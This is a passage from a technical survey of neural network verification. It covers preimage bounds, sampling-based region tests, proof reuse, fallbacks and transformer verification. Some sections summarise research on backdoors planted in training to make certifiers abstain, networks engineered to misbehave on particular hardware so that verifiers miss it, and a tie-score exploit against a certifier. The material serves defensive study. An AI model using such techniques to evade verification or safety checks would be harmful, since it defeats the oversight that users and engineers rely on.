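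Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, trace how this approach developed. Exact methods came first and worked only on small networks. In 2023, Kotha and colleagues bounded preimages from the outside. An outer bound on the safe set also includes some unsafe inputs. Bounding the unsafe set this way is more useful because everything outside that bound is safe. *PREMAP* and its 2024 predecessor combine inner and outer bounds and split the parts where the gap between them is largest. Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska extended this work in 2025.

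Each polytope in the inner bound has a proof. The share of Γ they cover is less certain, because nobody knows the volume of Γ. *PREMAP* estimates this share from random inputs and stops when the estimate reaches a target such as 90 per cent.

### Testing boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced together with AllDNN-Verification, uses random samples in place of proofs. The ε in its name is the side length of the smallest box it considers, not a distance for robustness. The method first turns the specification into a single margin, which is at least 0 when the output is acceptable, and then treats the input region as one large box:

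1. It draws n random inputs from the box and computes their margins.
2. If the lowest margin is at least 0, it accepts the box as safe.
3. If the highest margin is below 0, it rejects the box as unsafe.
4. Otherwise it splits the box and tests both parts in the same way.
5. If a mixed box has already shrunk to size ε, the method leaves it out of the safe list.

In the running example, the samples from [0, 2] are mixed, so the method cuts the interval at 1. It accepts [1, 2] and cuts [0, 1] at 0.5, then accepts [0.5, 1] and rejects [0, 0.5].

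A sampled range can be too narrow, unlike the bounds from interval arithmetic, so ε-ProVe may accept a box that contains violations. However, it guarantees with confidence α that at most a fraction 1 − R of each returned box's volume is unsafe.

The reasoning behind this is short. Suppose less than a fraction R of a box is safe. Each random input is then safe with a probability below R, and all n are safe with a probability below Rⁿ. For one box, the confidence is therefore at least 1 − Rⁿ. For m boxes to meet the limit together, (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ has to be at least α, which gives

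n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

With R = α = 0.99 and m = 100, α^(1/m) is about 0.9998995, and the expression in brackets is about 0.0001005. Its natural logarithm is −9.205, that of 0.99 is −0.01005, and the ratio is 915.9, so 916 samples per box are enough. A single box would need 459, so going from one box to 100 only roughly doubles the number of samples needed per box. The number of inputs to the network does not appear in the formula.

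Marzari and colleagues let m be the number of boxes the method returns. This seems slightly too generous, because every box tested could have been wrongly accepted as safe. If the search tested 10,000 boxes to find those 100, a strict calculation would use m = 10,000 and require 1,375 samples per box.

### What the samples can miss

If 1 per cent of a box is unsafe, 916 random samples will all miss the unsafe part about once in 10,000 attempts. If only 0.01 per cent is unsafe, they will all miss it 91 per cent of the time, and the method will accept the box. Random sampling will practically never find a single unsafe point, because a point has no volume, but an attacker who searches with gradients might. The guarantee permits all of these cases, since each box may be up to 1 per cent unsafe.

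This also happened in practice. For one small network, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned as safe. Two contained violations, which filled 0.031 and 0.049 per cent of their volume. With R = 0.995, the limit was 0.5 per cent (the paper mistakenly gives 0.05), so the guarantee held. They used 3,500 samples per box, and at that number a box that is 0.049 per cent unsafe passes the test about 18 per cent of the time.

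Ruling out every violation takes far more samples. Marzari's thesis gives a bound for this, based on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the lowest sampled margin is above 0.1 and L is 1. A violation can then exist only if no sample landed within 0.1 of the worst input in the box. With five inputs, about 87,000 samples reduce the chance that none lands that close to less than 1 per cent, provided the worst input is not too near the edge of the box. With 22 inputs, the same confidence takes about 6 × 10²⁴ samples. The thesis also gives a tighter estimate, which extrapolates from the gaps between the lowest sampled values and assumes that values near the minimum follow a particular kind of distribution.

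### Comparison with exact enumeration

The main experiments used R = 0.995, α = 0.999 and 3,500 samples per box. These are the results for seven networks, with exact values where a counter could finish:

| Network | Inputs | Boxes returned | Share of region returned as safe | Actual safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Small test network 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% (exact) | 0.3 s |
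| Small test network 68 | 2 | 252 | 31.1% | 31.7% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (sampled) | 61 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 53.0% | 55.9% (sampled) | 76 s |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 5 | 601 | 99.6% | 99.85% (exact) | 4 s |
| ACAS Xu 5.8 | 5 | 2,357 | 95.2% | 97.8% (exact) | 28 s |

Exact counting took more than three hours for each of the small networks. The exact ACAS Xu values come from the thesis. For the robot networks, the comparison is with an estimate of the safe share from a million random inputs, which takes less than a second to compute but does not locate any safe region.

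ε-ProVe found nearly all of the safe volume in these tests. The boxes are less useful as a picture of where the network fails. On ACAS Xu 5.8 they leave out nearly 5 per cent of the region, although only 2.2 per cent violates the property, so more than half of what they leave out is safe.

The theorem behind ε-ProVe also guarantees a minimum coverage. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, the method finds at least a share ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. This guarantee holds only if R > 1 − εᵈ. With five inputs scaled to [0, 1] and R = 0.995, ε must be more than 0.34. The guaranteed share is above zero only if k is at least 3, so the safe boxes would need sides longer than 1 and would not fit in the domain. The high coverage on ACAS Xu is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee at this setting.

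When a property holds everywhere in a region, ε-ProVe can accept the whole region at once. It did so for one ACAS Xu network and one robot network in 0.4 seconds each, and an ordinary verifier then confirmed that neither region contained a violation. For regions with both safe and unsafe inputs, Marzari and colleagues got the best results by cutting where the samples separate most cleanly into safe and unsafe. On ACAS Xu 2.1, this method covered 97.5 per cent of the region with 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds. Cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of the safe samples covered 83 per cent with 22,853 boxes and took over four minutes.

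### Fewer and larger boxes

Thousands of boxes are hard for an engineer to interpret, and on complex tasks the list can exhaust the computer's memory. In the thesis, Marzari attributes this to the single tree of splits that ε-ProVe builds. An early cut in the wrong place divides a large safe box, and the method never rejoins the pieces.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues proposed in 2025, grows many small trees instead. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains decision trees on random selections of them, each tree at most five cuts deep. Each leaf is a box, and the method collects the boxes that contain only safe samples. It then tests each of these boxes with fresh random inputs (1,379 for R = 0.995 and 99.9 per cent confidence) and discards the box if any input is unsafe. Boxes from different trees may overlap, so one tree can cover a safe area that another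 has cut in two.

On a simulated lunar lander, testing on fresh samples reduced the unsafe share of the returned volume from 3.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. However, RF-ProVe skips this test when a leaf already contains enough safe training samples. This weakens the guarantee, since the tree drew the box around those samples because they were safe. The 99.9 per cent confidence also applies to each box separately. The same calculation gives only about 87 per cent confidence that 136 boxes all meet the limit.

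Marzari and colleagues compared the methods on an aircraft collision avoidance task (VCAS) and on simulated control tasks. In DubinsRejoin, the hardest of these, a network controls an aircraft that has to rejoin a formation. The targets were 90 per cent of the safe set for VCAS and DubinsRejoin, and 75 per cent for the lunar lander:

| Task | Method | Regions | Share of safe set found | Unsafe share of the regions | Time |
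|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
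| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS there is little reason to give up the proof, since PREMAP finds equally few regions in 13 seconds and the search runs before deployment. The case for sampling is stronger on DubinsRejoin, where PREMAP missed the target after 11 minutes and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe reached the target with far fewer boxes, but up to 0.3 per cent of what it returned was unsafe, and nobody knows where in the boxes those inputs are. A verifier could try to prove the 136 boxes safe one by one, and any box that passed would have the same guarantee as a PREMAP region.

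### Why splitting stays expensive

Sampling makes each test fast, but it does not reduce the number of boxes that a complicated boundary requires. Halving each of 22 input ranges once gives over four million boxes. ε-ProVe avoids this growth by allowing at most 18 cuts to reach any box. On the robot networks, every box therefore leaves at least four of the 22 inputs uncut. On an MNIST image, a box could restrict at most 18 of the 784 pixels. If the class depends on more pixels than that, nearly every box will still be mixed after 18 cuts, and the method will return almost nothing.

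The RF-ProVe experiments went up to 30 inputs, on an artificial task where the method found over 75 per cent of the safe set and kept the unsafe share below 5 per cent. Marzari and colleagues left out image networks, partly because PREMAP and ε-ProVe already struggled with DubinsRejoin. They also argue that a compact region is less meaningful for images than for a controller. An engineer can interpret a range of speeds or distances, but a range of brightness for one pixel means little by itself.

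### Freeing the inputs that do not matter

Verified explanations provide a different way to find regions in high dimensions. They start from one input and identify which of its features the network's answer depends on. The procedure is similar to removing neurons from a pattern, but it lets input features vary instead.

The two-input network from the previous section assigns (1, −1) to class 1. Suppose each input can vary by up to 1. If x₂ stays at −1, the class is the same for every x₁ from 0 to 2, so a verifier can free x₁. Freeing x₂ as well would add the input (0, 0), where the scores are tied, so x₂ has to stay fixed. This proves the class for a line segment of inputs and explains the network's answer, which depends on x₂ within this range.

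An image needs many such checks, each of which may take a long branch-and-bound search. FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tests features in batches and reuses information from earlier checks. It can also count a feature as relevant when the verifier fails to reach an answer, which avoids the hardest searches. With these changes, it produced explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, far more than any other network in this section.

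The regions are sound and can be wide in hundreds of dimensions at once, but a region contains a new input only if the input matches every fixed feature exactly. Two photographs of the same object rarely match exactly at even a few dozen pixels, so a collection of such regions would seldom contain a new camera frame.

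## What guarantee remains when completeness is given up?

A verified explanation is a valid proof, but it seldom covers a new input. This lack of coverage is easy to confuse with two other weaknesses, those of a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" and a sampling test that tolerates some violations. The three weaknesses leave the user with different guarantees and need different remedies.

### Undecided, uncovered and excepted inputs

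The running example, in which the classifier answers "high" for every x from 0.5 upwards, shows all three.

On [1, 2], plain interval arithmetic is too loose to prove "high", so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property holds. A tighter method, such as CROWN, would prove it.

Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input in [1, 2], and engineers have stored that region. The input 0.7 has no proof because nobody has run the verifier on it. A better verifier would not change that until the engineers looked for more regions.

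A sampling test can accept a region that contains unsafe inputs. In the interval [0.49, 2], the inputs below 0.5 are "low" and make up about 0.7 per cent of the interval. If the test allows 1 per cent of a region to be unsafe, as ε-ProVe can, it may accept this interval without breaking its guarantee. With 459 random samples, it would miss all the "low" inputs about one time in 20. The input 0.495 would then lie in an accepted region and still violate the property.

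Only the sampling test gives up soundness. When a verifier returns "unknown" or an input lies outside every proved region, the system can detect that it has no proof and react. But a region accepted by sampling may contain exceptions that the system cannot detect, so it cannot react to them.

In randomized smoothing, 99.9 per cent confidence limits the chance of a false certificate for each input to 0.1 per cent, but it does not limit the unsafe share of a region. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that leaving abstentions out of the results would overstate this guarantee.

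The main approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What it establishes | For which inputs | When | Cost | Meaning of failure or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification of the whole domain | The specification holds everywhere | All, if engineers can describe the domain | Before use | Minutes for small controllers, out of reach for images | A timeout decides nothing |
| Verifier on each input | One class throughout the ε-ball | The current input and its neighbours | During use | About 0.23 s on a small MNIST network | Another class may be nearby, or the bounds are too loose |
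| Lipschitz network | One class throughout the ε-ball | The current input and its neighbours | During use | Very little time, but special training and some accuracy | As for the verifier |
| Randomized smoothing | One class within a radius, with 99.9% confidence | The current input and its neighbours | During use | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | The vote was too close |
| Mined region with a proof | The specification holds throughout the region | All inputs in the region | Proof before use, lookup during use | Minutes to days per region, then a quick lookup | No stored proof applies, but the input may be safe |
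| Mined region with a sampling test | At most a stated share of the region is unsafe | Most inputs in the region | Test before use, lookup during use | Seconds to minutes | No accepted region contains the input |
| Run-time monitor | The input is unfamiliar, or two answers conflict | Inputs that raise an alarm | During use | Often a few milliseconds or less | Silence proves nothing about nearby inputs |

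### Combining stored proofs with individual checks

The strengths of these methods suggest a combined design:

1. Before deployment, engineers mine regions, try to prove the specification on each one and store the regions where the proof succeeds.
2. When an input arrives, the system tests whether the ε-ball around it lies inside a stored region. If it does, the old proof applies.
3. Otherwise, a verifier checks this one ball.
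4. If that proof fails or misses the deadline, the system uses its fallback.

The stored region must contain the input's neighbours as well as the input itself. Running the network already gives the input's class, so the proof is useful because it also covers the neighbours. Suppose the region is [1, 2] and a sensor reads 1.05 with an error of up to 0.1. The true value could be 0.95, which the proof does not cover.

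For a box, the system can check that an input's whole ε-ball lies inside by moving every side inwards by ε and testing whether the input is still inside. An activation pattern needs more work, because the system has to show that each constrained neuron keeps its state throughout the ball. The proved pattern for the digit 1 covered 84 per cent of test images of a 1, so the share of those images whose whole ε-ball follows the pattern is at most 84 per cent.

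The closest published match to this design comes from Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. For most of the paper, they reuse proofs between different changes to the same image, but an appendix describes how to reuse them on new images:

1. The program takes the ε-ball around each training image and calculates bounds on the neuron values at a chosen layer. It keeps the balls that a verifier can prove robust.
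2. It groups similar sets of bounds and draws a box around each group.
3. An exact solver tries to prove that all neuron values in the box lead to the same class. If it finds a counterexample, the program can cut off that part of the box with a flat surface and try again.
4. The program merges boxes where the proof still succeeds, then keeps the ones that contain the most training examples.

During use, the verifier compares its bounds for each new ball with these boxes, or templates, and continues through the remaining layers only if no template contains the bounds. A failed match wastes only the comparison time. Fischer and colleagues prove that the method is sound no matter how the program found the templates, as long as each template has a valid proof and the verifier is sound.

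This covers every step except the fallback. Gopinath et al. and Geng et al. mine and prove patterns but do not build the later steps. Liu et al. verify each input and reject those that fail, and Leino et al. have their classifier abstain, but neither stores proved regions.

### An average of 41 milliseconds

Suppose that stored proofs cover 84 per cent of inputs, the membership test takes 1 ms and the verifier takes 250 ms. The average time per input is

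1 + 0.16 × 250 = 41 ms,

while the slowest input takes 251 ms. These figures are only illustrative, since no published system has been measured with all three.

Without stored proofs, every input would take 250 ms, about six times the current average of 41 ms. But a camera running at 30 frames a second would still create 30 × 41 = 1,230 ms of work every second, so a single processor would fall steadily behind. To keep up, the average would have to drop to 33 ms, which requires coverage of about 87 per cent.

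A deadline of 33 ms prevents the backlog, but the verifier can then never finish, so all the uncovered frames, about five a second, go to the fallback. To be useful here, the individual check must settle at least some inputs much faster than 250 ms.

A change in the inputs lowers coverage and raises the average time. If darker pictures reduce coverage to 60 per cent, the average rises to 101 ms. At 30 per cent it is 176 ms, and at zero it is 251 ms, slightly longer than with no stored proofs. The uncovered frames also tend to come one after another. If a tunnel makes every frame unfamiliar for five seconds, a single processor would need nearly 38 seconds to verify the 150 uncovered frames.

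In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of stored proofs can vary widely. They ran 750,000 checks on each network, each covering changes to some of the pixels in one of ten images. With templates at fixed layers, as in earlier work, the share of checks that matched a template ranged from zero to 89 per cent. Verification was at best 1.91 times as fast as without templates, but up to 14 per cent slower when matches were rare.

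They attribute much of this variation to differences in which neurons the checks leave undecided. A template must leave a neuron undecided if any check it covers does, so a template covering checks that leave different neurons undecided becomes too loose to prove. Networks trained for certified robustness generally had higher match rates than ordinary ones.

Das and colleagues built FastCert, which runs 200 sample checks on each image, then chooses where to place templates or decides to use none. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method. But a high template match rate does not always save much time. On one MNIST network, FastCert raised the rate from under 1 per cent to 89 per cent, yet verification was only 1.17 times as fast as without templates. The matches presumably came in late layers, after most of the calculation had been done.

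These tests reuse proofs between changes to the same image. Reusing them on a new camera frame is probably harder.

### What the system does without a proof

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some, such as a simpler model or handwritten rules, always give an answer but are less accurate. Others keep the quality of the answers but either take more resources, as a slower verifier or a human reviewer does, or refuse to answer, as a login system does when it denies access.

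If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, its average usefulness u and average cost c are

u = (1 − a) · u(network) + a · u(fallback)

c = c(network) + a · c(fallback)

Suppose the network is correct on 98 per cent of the answers it gives and the fallback is correct on 70 per cent of its answers. If the network abstains on 4 per cent of inputs, the whole system is correct 96.9 per cent of the time. This falls to 72.8 per cent if the network abstains on 90 per cent of inputs.

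A good fallback is easiest to find for a physical system with known safe outputs. Liu and colleagues mention a run-time method from 2018 that checks each output against a safety specification and switches to conventional software if the check fails. Engineers may be able to prove that this software is safe because its task is simpler than the network's. For example, it may only have to stop a vehicle, not drive it well.

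The switch to the fallback must still happen early enough. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres during a check that takes 251 ms. The system therefore has to start the check while at least 62 metres of road are clear. If the fallback relies on the same camera network to determine whether the road is clear, it has the same weakness as the system it replaces.

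Image classification often has no equivalent, because engineers use networks for tasks that no short program can do reliably, such as recognising traffic signs. There is no safe default class either, since treating every unclear sign as a stop sign could cause a collision on a motorway. Usually the system has to ask a person or collect more information. *Playing it Safe* (2019) gives the example of a medical model that withholds its diagnosis and recommends further tests, an approach that works when the patient can wait.

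Engineers can also choose how often the system needs the fallback. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a classifier that can answer "don't know". A stricter threshold makes the classifier more likely to withstand an attack, but also makes it answer "don't know" more often on ordinary inputs.

### Attacks that cause abstentions

An attacker who cannot make the system accept a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally until an image contains a particular mark, and then the verifier can no longer prove that the network's answers are robust.

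In the most extreme test on MNIST, the attacker controlled the training. On marked images, the share of answers with a proof at radius 0.05 fell from 95 per cent to zero, although the network still classified 98.6 per cent of these images correctly. The system would have to discard nearly all of these correct answers. On unmarked images, accuracy and the share with a proof hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

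An attacker who could only add examples to the training data also reduced the share of inputs with a proof, by up to about 85 percentage points with 1 per cent of altered examples. The paper's abstract gives 95 points for this case, but the tables show that figure only for an attacker who controls the training. On a traffic-sign network trained for provable robustness, the share at radius 0.01 fell from 73 to 32 per cent. Even without an attack, this network would have sent more than a quarter of the signs to the fallback.

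Three existing defences against backdoors helped little. Two failed to detect the backdoor, probably because they look for signs that the network favours a particular wrong class. The third, which removes inactive neurons, raised the share of marked digits with a proof from 16 to 38 per cent at its strongest setting, compared with 91 per cent for unmarked digits.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load. Suppose an app store scans 10,000 apps a day for malware and sends 2 per cent, or 200, to human reviewers. If an attacker hides a trigger in a popular software library and the system abstains on half of all apps, the reviewers will have 5,000 to review that day.

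Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. One possible objection is that the attack requires access to the training process or data, which a careful developer can restrict. But an attacker may not need a backdoor, since moving an input close to a decision boundary also makes a robustness check fail.

Engineers can bound in advance how much a small change to an input can reduce its robustness radius. If an input has radius r and an attacker moves it by at most δ, the new input has a radius of at least r − δ, because the ball of radius r − δ around the new input lies inside the original ball. In the running example, the radius at x = 2 is 1.5. An attacker who can move the input by at most 0.5 cannot reduce the radius below 1, so a complete verifier will still pass the new input at ε = 0.9.

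If 90 per cent of inputs have a radius above 2ε, an attacker limited to changes of ε can force abstentions on at most 10 per cent. This is the kind of worst-case limit that Lorenz and colleagues ask for, but it does not cover the marks in their experiments, which change a few pixels by much more than ε. The limit may also fail for an incomplete verifier. Fischer and colleagues note that DeepZ, the verifier they use, can verify a larger ball but fail to verify a smaller one.

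Lorenz and colleagues also write that a certificate at run time guarantees that nobody manipulated the input. This claim is too strong, because manipulated inputs can have certificates too. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that users can reliably act only on a missing certificate. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can use certificates as a guide. In the combined design, hiding the certificate may not be enough, because an answer after 1 ms reveals that the input matched a stored region.

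### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

In the first calculation, the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2⁵³, so the 1 disappears. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1 with 64-bit ones.

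In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built MNIST networks that behave differently on different computers. A few added neurons calculate a sum whose result depends on the computer, and that result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. The network is 98.11 per cent accurate when it works normally and 0.11 per cent accurate otherwise.

Even the number of images processed at once can change a network's accuracy. One of their networks, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics card, had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in groups of ten. Tests on groups of ten would therefore miss the failure that users see on single images.

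They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. The results depended on what triggered the bad behaviour:

| Trigger | Configurations that missed it | Did it occur in the test environments? |
|---|---|---|
| A change of numerical precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Many different orders of addition | 0 of 10 | Yes, in five of eight |
| Orders that verifiers cover less often | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one of eight |
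| A few rare orders | 10 of 10 | No |

The verifiers' proofs could be correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic and still be false for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues designed these networks to exploit that difference, so the experiment does not show how often it affects ordinary networks. Rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two class scores are almost equal. The risk is greater when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

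Bound propagation can be sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order of operations and accounts for the same precision and rounding. It can do this if the order is fixed, but parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. The verifier would then need bounds that hold for every order. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the lowest possible result. They suspect finding it is NP-hard.

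### Stricter rules for counterexamples

The 2026 verification competition also had to deal with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. In the running example, the claim that every input in [0.5, 2] is "high" is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit 0.49995, which is "low", as a counterexample. A proof and a counterexample could therefore both count as correct.

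Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly within the original region. They run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output. If the output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

These rules make the verdicts reproducible, but the organisers check only counterexamples, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

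### How much closer a run-time check comes

A verifier that runs during use can work with the system's current hardware and software, whereas a stored proof may date from before an update. But even on the same computer, the verifier's calculations may still differ from the network's, because it is a separate program that may add numbers in a different order or process many cases at once, while the network processes one image.

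A run-time check has the advantage that it can use the deployed network's actual answer. If rounding triggers a backdoor and the deployed network classifies a 3 as an 8, the verifier has to prove that the exact network answers 8 throughout the ball. The exact network answers 3 at the centre, so a sound verifier cannot prove this, and the system uses its fallback. A stored region gives the same protection if the system compares the region's proved class with the current answer. In both cases, the comparison covers only the current input, and the deployed network may still differ from the exact one on a neighbouring input that the system never runs.

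Randomized smoothing comes closer because it samples from the deployed network. But its theory also assumes an ideal procedure, and Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack that exploits the difference between that theory and a practical implementation.

The checking program can also contain ordinary mistakes. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found one in the code that Leino and colleagues used to certify individual outputs. When all the class scores were equal, the program certified the answer at every radius. Under GloRo's formula, it should have certified the answer at none, since the smallest change could break the tie. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for inputs that produced equal scores, and Tobler et al. confirmed that this worked on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10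 models.

They responded by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. Their program calculates the Lipschitz bounds once and reuses them for every output, so they do not have to repeat the proof about the program for each image.

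## How far do these methods reach on transformers and language models?

Most of the networks so far have been ReLU networks that classify small images or control vehicles. Language models use a different design, the transformer. Researchers have verified complete transformers only when these were small classifiers or had only a few inputs. In larger language models, they have proved properties of single layers. Other methods provide guarantees about a language model's prompts or actions without verifying the model itself.

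### The vision transformers in the 2026 competition

A transformer processes its input as a list of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark with two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. According to Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. One has two layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. The models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

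The specification is local robustness when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. The team removed images that a CROWN-like method could verify easily and those for which it found an adversarial example. This left 100 images per network, each with a time limit of 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200. The organisers check only counterexamples, and images with known counterexamples had been removed, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed, as the benchmark's description warns. ACT decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on two other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may still be correct, but 123 is the safer figure. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle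 such cases.

Verifying larger transformers is feasible when they have few inputs. Another benchmark includes image generators, some of them vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but an attention head also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. For each token, it calculates three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, and uses those weights to average the value vectors. If the input can vary, so can both factors in each of these products.

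Suppose a query component q and a key component k both lie between 0 and 2. Since k is at most 2, the product qk is at most 2q, and likewise at most 2k. Both bounds are linear, so a method like CROWN can pass either one on to the next layer.

Now suppose the next step needs an upper limit on qk − q − k. The true maximum is 0. The first bound gives

2q − q − k = q − k,

which can be as high as 2, and the second gives k − q, which can also reach 2. But the average of the two bounds, qk ≤ q + k, gives exactly 0.

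*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents BuFFeT, a verifier that searches for good mixtures of this kind. The smaller of two bounds U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). BuFFeT replaces this ReLU with a line whose slope is between 0 and 1, as CROWN does for an undecided neuron. A slope of 0 gives U₁, a slope of 1 gives U₂, and a slope of one half gives their average. One version of BuFFeT chooses 0 or 1 by a simple rule, while a slower version adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

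There are many slopes to choose because, in a layer with a hidden size of 512, calculating the attention scores for a 20-token sentence takes 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 products. Averaging the values takes additional products.

The experiments used networks that classify short film or restaurant reviews as positive or negative. These networks had one to six layers and were about 83 per cent accurate on one data set and 91 per cent on the other. The experiments also included TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language network. For each of 1,400 tasks, the verifiers searched for the largest radius within which one word could vary without changing the class. BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method it builds on when the network had one layer, and its radius was up to 3.6 times as large when the network had six. BuFFeT's slower version did worse than the earlier method on only one task.

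Limiting the Lipschitz constant, as GloRo does, would avoid these calculations. But attention works by reacting strongly to particular tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a global limit suppresses these reactions. The paper interprets earlier experiments as showing that training with such a limit reduces accuracy and yields certificates too weak to justify the loss.

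### What counts as a region of text?

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot change by 1 per cent. It can only become another word. The obvious region, all texts up to a certain length, is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier which only runs the model and reads its answers may have to try every text. A verifier that also uses the weights can treat many inputs at once, but only if they form a set with a simple description. One such set is the texts that fit a template. "Can I take [medicine] with [medicine]?" with 1,000 medicines describes a million questions, few enough to check one by one.

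Paraphrases are harder to describe as an input region. "The film was dull" and "I nearly fell asleep" can express the same opinion without sharing a word, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A ball defined by the number of changed words therefore can't contain all the paraphrases of a sentence without also containing sentences that mean something else.

Researchers usually work instead with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. A small change to these numbers is well defined. BuFFeT's region is a ball around the embedding of one word. Almost none of the points in this ball represent a word. A synonym may also lie outside the ball, in which case the proof does not cover it.

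A region can follow known synonyms more closely. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) takes the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Repeating this for each word in a sentence covers every combination of synonyms. If ten words have five options each, counting the original, then ten hulls built from 50 points cover 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) sentences. But the region leaves out paraphrases that change the sentence's structure, and it still contains points between the word embeddings.

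### Boxes around paraphrases

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition applies this idea to whole sentences, with two classifiers for safety-related tasks. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other concerns medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice.

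The benchmark's authors built each region in four steps:

1. They took a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise.
2. They made variants by changing letters and words, and used a language model to rephrase the whole sentence.
3. A language model called Sentence-BERT converted the variants into embeddings. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
4. They drew the smallest box that contains all these embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the correct class.

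The verifier analyses only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds per instance, proving 418 and finding violations in 662.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and three variants of a sentence lie at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 1). The smallest box around them is the unit square, which includes the corner (1, 1). That corner is far from all three variants and may not correspond to any sentence. If the classifier fails only there, the verifier will correctly report a violation, although users may never encounter it. A fourth variant at (1.3, 0.5) lies outside the square, so a proof for the square would not cover it. In 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners, so most of them are not near any variant.

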